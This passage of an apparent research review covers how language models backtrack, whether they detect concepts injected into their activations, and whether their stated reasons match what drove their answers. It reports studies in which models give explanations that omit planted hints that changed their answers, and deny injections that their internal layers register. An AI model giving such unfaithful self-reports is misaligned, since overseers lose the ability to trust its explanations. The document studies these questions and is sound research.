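The inserted confidence number doesn't identify the error, yet it led to more repairs in every model. It also made some correct work wrong. The effect on backtracking was clearest when the prompt told models to re-examine their steps if confidence fell below 50%. After an inserted 10%, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% from correct ones, and Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of both. In these two models, backtracking depended on the inserted text and hardly at all on whether there was an error.

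A monitor that inserts doubt must therefore be right often enough to make up for the damage. If doubt raises accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ after wrong steps and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{sound}}$ after sound ones, the share of flagged steps that are truly wrong has to exceed

$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sound}}}{\Delta_{\text{wrong}}+\Delta_{\text{sound}}}$$

For Llama, without the added instruction, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For Qwen it is 36%.

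Theron's experiment supports the conclusion that the models' stated confidence doesn't reflect the errors they make as they write. It doesn't establish Theron's broader conclusion that the models fail to detect those errors as they write. Goel and colleagues' probes detected corrupted steps almost perfectly, so the activations may contain a signal that is missing from the stated confidence.

The absence of a "wait" is also poor evidence that a model can't find its mistake, because the word can evidently start a correction as well as announce one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same errors when presented as someone else's and as their own. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarises that work, models often corrected an error attributed to someone else but missed it in their own output.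 This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 models, and appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. In *Self-Correction Bench*, appending "But" raised accuracy on school mathematics problems with inserted errors from about 18% to 61%.

### What comes before a reversal in a reasoning model

Reasoning models often write "wait" and change direction unprompted. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. They averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before it changed direction, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted its average activations elsewhere. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often.

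The researchers then computed the direction from the base model's activations on the same texts, using Llama-3.1-8B before its reasoning training. This direction worked about as well on the reasoning model, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. Kirin suspected that Ouro lacked this kind of connection.

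That direction is only part of the mechanism. Its effect is not simply to make the word "wait" more likely. But it is present in many passages without a reversal, and it predicts poorly when one will occur. Random noise also raised the number of "waits" somewhat. Ward and colleagues counted words in the steering tests, so the results don't show whether the extra reversals corrected anything.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a stronger version of the idea with a hybrid system. The base model writes the text, while a reasoning model's activations determine when to steer the base model towards behaviours such as backtracking. But the researchers train the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so some of the skill could come from the vectors rather than the base model.

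In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that make "wait" more or less likely in the same model that Ward and colleagues used. Features found only in the reasoning model were more common among those that make "wait" less likely than among those that make it more likely, so training may also have taught the model when to carry on. Steering with each of four features separately lengthened solutions to 100 mathematics problems by 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering, and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with the four features.

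A signal related to expected success also changes before a model backtracks. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) wrote conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs. They recorded Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule, and used the difference as a direction. On competition mathematics, activations along this direction were lower in solutions where the model backtracked, and they dropped shortly before it did so. Steering the model upwards along the direction made backtracking less common, and steering it downwards made backtracking more common. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for confidence changed the probability of backtracking about as much as a direction made from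 examples of backtracking.

These results fit a suggestion by Kumaran and colleagues that reasoning models have learned to act on an internal error signal like the one in Gemma. But the success a model expects can differ from its actual success. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen to prefer a particular word, then asked them to use it in a program's variable names. The models explained their code less, just as they did when steered upwards, apparently because the irrelevant word had raised the signal of expected success.

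The timing is also less clear in other models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each step. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in solutions where the probe was highly confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other solutions. Sudden changes in the probe's prediction did not reliably come before these steps, and the order varied with the model, the questions and the length of text examined.

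A model can change its answer before writing any text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that repeatedly updates its internal state before it writes, and read its preferred answer after each of 30 updates. On 260 multiple-choice questions, it switched from one settled answer to another in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The model had written nothing yet, so imitated phrases and visible mistakes can't explain these switches. The paper breaks down abandoned answers only for the three wrong options, so it's unclear how often the model gave up a right answer.

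### How often reversals help

Most apparent checking doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They identified each possible answer stated in a solution and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the later answers matched the one before, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

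*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1. Checking after an initial answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. Neither result includes mistakes that a model corrects before it first states an answer, when reversals may be more useful. *Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A "wait" tends to extend the reasoning when it comes before the answer's probability jumps, and to double-check it when it comes afterwards.

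Training on solutions that contain more checking improves accuracy, mostly by making the first answer better. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off at either the first or the sixth stated answer, keeping the amount of text equal. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, with 3.75 from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

Solutions in which a model changes strategy partway through are less accurate than others. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected more than a million solutions from small models during reasoning training and used GPT-4o to label these changes, which it found in 6.3% of solutions. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of solutions with a change and 32.7% of those without. After controlling for the problem, a change was still associated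 with a drop in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. Across all tasks, the model's figures were 2.6% and 16.4%, but that comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the changes came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved.

This doesn't show that the changes did harm, since a model may change course because an attempt is already going badly. It may also change course too late. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions at ten points and had the model continue from each. In the examples shown, continuations from early points often succeeded, but after some point the success rate fell sharply and stayed low. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that, among 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, the wrong ones contained more backtracking and more late bursts of it. *AhaPro* (2026), which separates reflective phrases from real improvements in the reasoning,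 notes that a model can also reach a better intermediate result and then fail to use it.

### Suppressing and forcing reversals

If reversals rarely change the answer, stopping them should barely affect accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a rule that ends the reasoning once it contains a few plausible answers. It reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9 points, a small loss but comparable to the gain from reflection. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) bans words such as "wait" while the model writes. This tests whether the words are necessary, but the model can still reconsider in other words or without saying so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer after researchers insert an error, even when the written reasoning remains wrong.

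Telling a model to reconsider can raise accuracy considerably. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran each question a second time with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass fixed 50,574 answers and broke 23,500. These were about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones, so accuracy rose because most answers were wrong to begin with. All the wordings they compared told the model to reconsider, so we can't tell how much a neutral sentence and the same amount of extra reasoning would have achieved.

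Whether backtracking helps depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that forcing models to backtrack improved their performance by up to 60% on arithmetic with altered rules, where they normally reasoned without backtracking. On factual questions, backtracking made them worse. The models did not choose well when to backtrack.

### A protocol for finding the cause

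1. **Look for corrections where nothing is wrong.** Run the model without steering, or examine sound steps at the same depth as the wrong ones. If it reverses about as often there, the phrase is probably a habit or a response to a cue in the prompt.
2. **Give the text to a fresh reader.** Stop just before the correction. If the original model was steered, the reader can be the same model without steering. Otherwise, use a different model of similar ability, because the same one would compute the same activations again. If the reader corrects the error as often, the text is enough to explain the correction.
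3. **Keep the text fixed and change the suspected signal.** Strengthen or remove it just before the correction, and do the same with random directions of equal size. If only the suspected signal changes how often the model reverses, it is part of the cause. When the fresh reader also corrects the error, the signal probably comes from the text. When the reader misses it, the signal may carry information that the text doesn't.
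4. **Score every reversal, including the failures.** Compare the fix and break rates with those of equally long continuations that begin with a neutral phrase. If training or prompting produces more reversals but each is no more likely to help, the model has become readier to reverse, not better at correcting itself.

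## Planting an internal state and asking the model about it

In ordinary use, a model that seems to describe its own internal state may only be describing the text. Concept injection tests for this by planting a state that can't be inferred from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, and several groups have since repeated the test on models with public weights.

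### How the test works

1. Derive a vector for a concept. Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The remainder, $v$, stands for dust.
2. Add the vector at that layer. The activations $h$ become $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.
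3. Ask. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. Run the same prompt with nothing planted.

Trials with nothing planted measure how often a model falsely claims to notice something. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its claims were no help in telling the two apart.

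Naming the right concept is also weak evidence by itself, because a model steered towards dust may mention dust whatever the question. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Another Claude model judged the replies.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%.

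Most trials failed. With weak injections, the models usually denied noticing anything, though the concept sometimes appeared in the denial. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". With strong injections, the concept dominated the reply or the reply became incoherent. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

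### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey calls a model's description of its own state introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that has just written three sentences about dust can work out from them that someone is steering it towards dust.
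- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before or while putting it into words. Suppose a planted vector makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about". The finished sentence is true, but nothing in the model recognised the thought beforehand.

A report is faithful if it is both accurate and grounded. The successful trials support both properties, because the model answers the same prompt differently when nothing is planted. Requiring the model to make its claim before it names the concept addresses internality.

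Lindsey does not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. The argument for it is that injecting a vector for dust should make the word "dust" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it should make "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely. Some further step has to connect the injected vector to that report, and most of the later research is about identifying that step.

### Does injection simply produce more "yes" answers?

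The vector might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They measured how much an injection raised the model's score for YES relative to NO, and counted a detection whenever that relative score rose above its usual level. By that measure, the model detected 97.3% of strong injections at the earliest layer.

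They then planted the same vectors and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for YES rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model's usual score on the injection question was −3.96, so on average it still leaned towards NO after the rise. *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar rise in other open models on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

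A lack of false alarms doesn't rule out this kind of explanation. Suppose a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is −4 in every control trial, so it always says no, and that an injection moves this difference up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 4. The difference will then be above zero in 16% of injected trials. The model will have a detection rate of 16% and no false alarms, although it has detected nothing. Steering can also make it name the injected concept.

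As a control, Lindsey planted vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The model did not answer yes more often. But this result depends on how firm the initial "no" was. In the example above, a question with a starting score of −10 would flip to yes in fewer than 1% of trials. The fairest control questions are ones where the model's initial "no" is about as weak as it is for the question about injection.

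Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, came closer to this by keeping the wording about injection and changing what they asked. At one setting, the steered Qwen3-235B answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it answered yes to the question about itself more often than to any of the others. A tendency to say yes therefore explains some of the detections in this model, and nearly all of them at some layers, but part of the effect is specific to the question about itself.

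Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends on a single direction in Gemma's activations that leads to "yes". If it did, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both trigger a detection. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting and steered along the difference between the two concepts in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detections. This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but it does not exclude the possibility that steering in either direction disturbs the model in a way that weakens its usual "no".

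A model might also say yes because that lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey controlled for this by inviting Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available models in their families. Among usable replies, Qwen claimed a detection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama claimed a detection in up to 31.7% and named the right concept in at most 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

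When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the content should make wrong guesses close in meaning to the right answer, such as "river" for "ocean". These models instead defaulted to common, concrete and pleasant words.

Three further experiments point the same way:

- The researchers put the planted word into the model's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. With the word in the text but nothing planted, there were still no false alarms.
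- They stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers.

The models apparently decide early that something is wrong, then guess which concept was planted. If steering continues, it gradually makes the right word more likely. A correct answer in those cases probably comes from the steering itself, not from recognising the planted state. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

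In the successful replies that make up Lindsey's 20%, the model may therefore be faithfully reporting only that something is unusual, and the rest may be a lucky or steered guess. Its descriptions of how the thought felt have even less support. Lindsey warns that details such as an injection seeming "overly intense" may be confabulated.

### How Gemma's "no" becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the detection step inside Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate part of a layer and break its calculation into features researchers can examine.

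Macar and colleagues found features that push Gemma towards answering "no" and called them gates. The gates are most active when nothing is planted, and many of them also respond to text around negative answers. The researchers also found hundreds of thousands of features earlier in the network that they call evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as an injection in a particular direction gets stronger. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, and Gemma can answer "yes" when the gates' activity is low enough.

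To test this account, the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their values from a run with nothing planted. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from runs with a planted concept into runs without one, Gemma claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. By contrast, the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect. Resetting the gates left naming largely intact. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim of detection, it named the right concept 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% without the reset. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detecting from naming.

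The gates could also fit the disturbance explanation. If they support "no" answers in general, an injection that suppresses them might make the model less likely to answer "no" to many questions. Measuring the same gates while the model answers unrelated questions would show how specific they are.

The training that follows pretraining strongly affected detection. OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from each stage, so the researchers could see when detection appeared. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They also ran their own short training experiments from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

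| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further training to imitate the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Further training with DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Learning from contrasts between better and worse answers seems to be what matters, since imitating the better answers alone did not help. The subject of the answers mattered little. No single type of training data was necessary, and each type alone produced at least a small difference.

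DPO could have taught the model to compare its state with its context, or to answer "no" unless a disturbance overrides that default. Gemma's main gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base model than in the finished one, which suggests that the default is at least part of the explanation.

### Denials that the middle layers contradict

If a firm "no" is part of the mechanism, it may also hide cases where the model detected the planted concept. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They planted a concept during the first turn of a conversation, stopped steering, and asked about it in the next turn. Qwen almost always said no, but the injection had moved its scores very slightly towards "yes".

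Researchers can look for such a shift earlier in the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer's activations to show which words they already make likely. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, this method could detect the injection in Qwen's middle layers even when the model's answer gave no sign of it. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how a model might detect an injection raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

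Lederman and Mahowald found the same suppression in their two larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, and the last layers brought it back down. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the rise. The middle layers may still have favoured "no", because a large multiple of a tiny ratio can still be small.

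Training models to refuse requests may contribute to the denials, perhaps because it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses for refusals, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed vector on 400 concepts. This vector raised detection of 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms.

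Macar and colleagues conclude that the models have more ability than they normally show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cautions that fine-tuning for such a task may install a new mechanism instead. Against this, Macar and colleagues found that the same layers were still the best places for an injection after training. Either way, a model's "no" is poor evidence that nothing inside it registered the injection, since in these cases the monitoring signal is present and the report is false.

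### Asking where the planted state is

A bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose among numbered sentences. Hahami and colleagues therefore injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

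Both abilities depended on planting the vector in early layers and were at chance when it was planted midway through the network. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs many later layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that the disturbance fades as it passes through them.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the option of answering "none" and found which parts of three models produce the answer. They planted a vector at one of ten words and read the model's choice from its scores for the first token of the reply, so no judge had to interpret the reply. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

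Two groups of attention heads affected the model's answer in different ways. Gate heads, in the middle layers, affected whether the model named a position at all. When the researchers copied the outputs of 32 gate heads from an injected run into a clean one, the model named positions more often. Copying clean outputs into an injected run made it answer "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer affected which position the model named. Directing their attention to a different word usually made the model name that word's position, though less reliably in Gemma.

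The researchers then combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model usually answered with the router heads' position. But when the gate heads had their clean values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads' outputs still carried the position.

These gate heads are different from the gates in Macar and colleagues' study, which found that no single attention head mattered much for detection. The difference may come from the tasks. In Lindsey's protocol, the vector is present at the token where the model starts its answer, whereas in Zou and colleagues' test, attention has to carry the information there from an earlier word.

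The accuracy figures are for concepts that were already easy to locate, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 that each model located best in preliminary trials. Llama also did badly when nothing was planted and the positions were labeled with shuffled digits, correctly answering "none" in only 13% of trials.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how much locating an injection requires of a model by comparing OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe. They planted a vector in one of nine sentences, at the very start of the network, and trained the probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

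| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The injection was easy to detect with a probe long before the model could report it. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe identified the location correctly 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the probe's training labels were shuffled. The network's structure alone therefore carries some information about the location forward.

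The probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none, so the gap early in training doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The probe also doesn't show which information the model later used for its answers. The result does show that a model can succeed at this task without a general ability to inspect its own computation, by reading a signal that a very simple classifier can also read.

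The injected vector was also very large, four times as long as the typical activations it was added to. If it was perpendicular to them, it made up about 94% of the squared length of the result. Adding it at the start of the network, before the model has done much with the words, may be close to replacing the sentence with gibberish, which a model can often spot by reading. When Rubin and colleagues planted the vector at layer 6 instead, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

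Half of Rubin and colleagues' trials used random vectors. The model located the vector in 89.6% of all trials, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. Zou and colleagues found that their models located random vectors less often than chance. Apparently, a model can locate a meaningless disturbance only when it is strong enough.

OLMo 3's base model can say where an injection is, whereas the base models that Macar and colleagues tested could not reliably say whether there was one. The tasks differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that pretraining enables a model to use information about disturbances and preference training gives it a threshold for reporting one.

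### Unusual, or tampered with?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that injection tests require privileged access, since the text is the same with and without the vector, but disputes that they show a model knows someone has altered its activations. Lindsey's test has only normal and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The success rate therefore can't show which of the two the model is detecting.

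To separate them, the researchers added trials that made the model's state unusual through the prompt, with nothing planted in its activations. In an extra instruction, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

When the only options were "injected" and "normal", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, raising few false alarms in normal trials and detecting some injections. But they also often labeled prompt-only trials as injected. The researchers then added a third option for tampering with the text. Llama did little better than chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to say nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three.

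The confusion with two options is understandable. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi, and can't choose the prompt as the source, might reasonably call the obsession a planted thought. The test with three options is fairer, but its result is hard to interpret. The models failed prompt-only trials that they could have got right just by reading the instruction, which suggests that they had trouble with the question. The same trouble could make them fail the injection trials.

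Still, anyone making the stronger claim has the burden of proof. These models have not been shown to tell an altered activation from an odd prompt, and a general sensitivity to anything unusual explains their successes.

Some evidence from Claude supports the other side. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into the models while they read a sentence, then asked them either to report their thought or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both tasks better than chance, so the injection did not simply make them see words that weren't there. However, distinguishing a thought from a sentence is easier than distinguishing an injected thought from one caused by a prompt.

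Zou and colleagues reject the contrast. They argue that detecting an unusual internal state is introspection if the model's report depends on the state, does not go through the model's output, and is more than a direct translation of the state into words. Comșa and Shanahan, whose definition is less demanding, would presumably agree. Part of this dispute is therefore about what introspection means, and both sides can accept that the models sometimes detect a disturbance.

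### A representation about a representation

Under the stronger definition in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a report must depend on privileged access and come from second-order computation. "Second-order" here means that one state in the network represents something about another, such as "my normal representation has changed" or "I produced that answer by guessing". In Fleming and Daw's model, the term instead means a judgement with partly separate evidence.

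Introspection requires more than using a hidden state, because every layer of a network uses the hidden states before it. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of sentiment, but that wouldn't usually be called introspection. The paper compares the additional requirement to reflection in programming. A reflective program uses the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

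Accuracy can't establish that a model represents its own state as altered. A rule that only checks the size of the activations would be right every time if every injection made them larger and nothing else in the test did. A system that represented its own state as altered would give the same answers on those trials, so running more trials of the same kind or finding a model with a higher score can't distinguish the two.

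The paper suggests evidence that could distinguish a representation of abnormal processing from a simple rule that treats large activations as a sign of injection. The supposed representation should respond to the different kinds of abnormality it is meant to cover. Other processes should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer or change course. Researchers should also separate what it is meant to represent from the cue that triggers it. To test the simple rule, they could make the activations large without an injection, then inject a vector without making them larger. The rule would wrongly report an injection in the first case and miss the injection in the second.

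By these standards, the circuit that Macar and colleagues found is suggestive but incomplete evidence. It responds to disturbances in many directions, so it does generalise. But its main gate correlates strongly with the strength of the injection (−0.85) and only weakly with whether Gemma reports a detection (−0.23), as one would expect from a component that measures the size of a disturbance. No one has yet tested whether Gemma uses the signal for anything besides answering the question.

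Even the experiment with three options would not settle whether a model represents its own states, as the paper acknowledges. A model could learn to recognise some signature of injections without representing its states, and a system that did represent them might be unable to identify what caused them.

### Replications across open models

Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research for Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of open models, examined how models' accurate reports relate to their trained denials of having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for.

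Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. That conclusion depends partly on Shiller's assumption that we should not expect current training to produce introspection. Under that assumption, if an explanation without introspection covers most of the data, that is enough to cast doubt on the rest.

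The review can't settle the question for Claude, because Lindsey's best results came from Anthropic's own models and outsiders can't plant vectors in those. Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. Given how much the Qwen results depended on the control questions, the most useful step would be to repeat Lederman and Mahowald's closest controls on the Claude models.

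### What success would show about ordinary processing

Planted states are worth studying because we might learn about natural ones from them. In their post on Qwen, vgel and colleagues write that if models can detect injected concepts, "it stands to reason" that they can also access their naturally occurring activations. The inference is plausible in one respect. Detecting an injected concept shows that information can travel from activations to a report without passing through the text, so nothing in the design of a transformer prevents faithful reports.

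But detecting an injection is a special case, because the planted concept clashes with its context. A model could detect that clash without being able to describe its ordinary states. In normal operation, a model's activations usually fit their context, so a mechanism that detects mismatches would have little to detect. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural situation and that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural ones.

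In another of Lindsey's experiments, one closer to normal use, the researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also planted the concept of bread in the activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the change in its answer came from the activations. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model checks its earlier state to decide whether it produced a word. A simpler possibility is that the injection made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so the word no longer looked out of place.

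This mechanism can help with error correction only if mistakes disturb the network in a way it can detect. A wrong answer to a trivia question may come from normal processing of a false association, with nothing unusual for the evidence carriers to pick up. Researchers could check by recording Gemma's gates while it answers trivia questions. If the gates also responded when Gemma was about to give a wrong answer, and did so more reliably than the signal at the line break after the answer, the mechanism would be useful for catching errors. If they responded only to planted vectors, the mechanism would detect tampering but not ordinary mistakes.

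Success with planted concepts would be even weaker evidence that a model can explain its decisions. To report that something unusual is present, a model only needs to detect when one signal passes a threshold. To explain why it chose an answer, it would need to identify which of many ordinary influences made the difference, and Qwen's wrong guesses of "apple" suggest that models can be poor at identifying even a single strong influence.

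## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer without looking inside the network. They change a suspected cause, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions that cause.

### Scoring a planted hint

Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once as they stand and once with an added line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. On 100 questions, the model switches to the option in the hint. If its explanations mention the hint in 30 of those 100 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. The other 70 explanations leave out what apparently changed the model's answer.

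The hint may not have caused every switch, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. If asking again without the hint also moves 10 answers to the same options, the hint caused only about 90 of the 100 switches. A perfectly honest model would then mention it about 90 times.

The researcher also needs to check the answers that the hint did not change, because a model that always mentions the hint would score 100% on the answers that the hint did change. If a model mentions the hint in 80% of changed answers and 80% of unchanged ones, its explanations don't help us tell the two apart. A model that mentions it in 50% of changed answers and 5% of unchanged ones has a lower acknowledgement rate, but its explanations are far more informative.

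Studies differ in what they count as acknowledging a hint. A model can write "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose B. Some studies count this as an acknowledgment, while others require the model to give the hint as a reason for its answer. Studies also differ in whether the model explains itself before or after it answers. Reasoning written before the answer can help produce it, but a model that explains itself afterwards may construct the explanation from the question and the answer alone.

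### Hints and addition, 2023 to 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reason step by step through 13 sets of difficult questions, with cues planted in the prompt. One cue was a suggested answer, and another was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Cues that pointed to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

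Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both mentioned hints more often than the 2023 models.

In the same year, another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the sum, while a parallel route works out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey cites mistaken accounts of calculation as self-reports that fail the accuracy criterion.

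Carrying the 1 gives the right answer, and any arithmetic textbook describes it. The model probably learned to add by predicting sums and learned to describe addition from human explanations, so the skill and the description could develop separately. A hint test could not have revealed the mismatch because the prompt contained no cue to remove, so the researchers had to trace the calculation itself.

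### Acknowledgement rates in 2026

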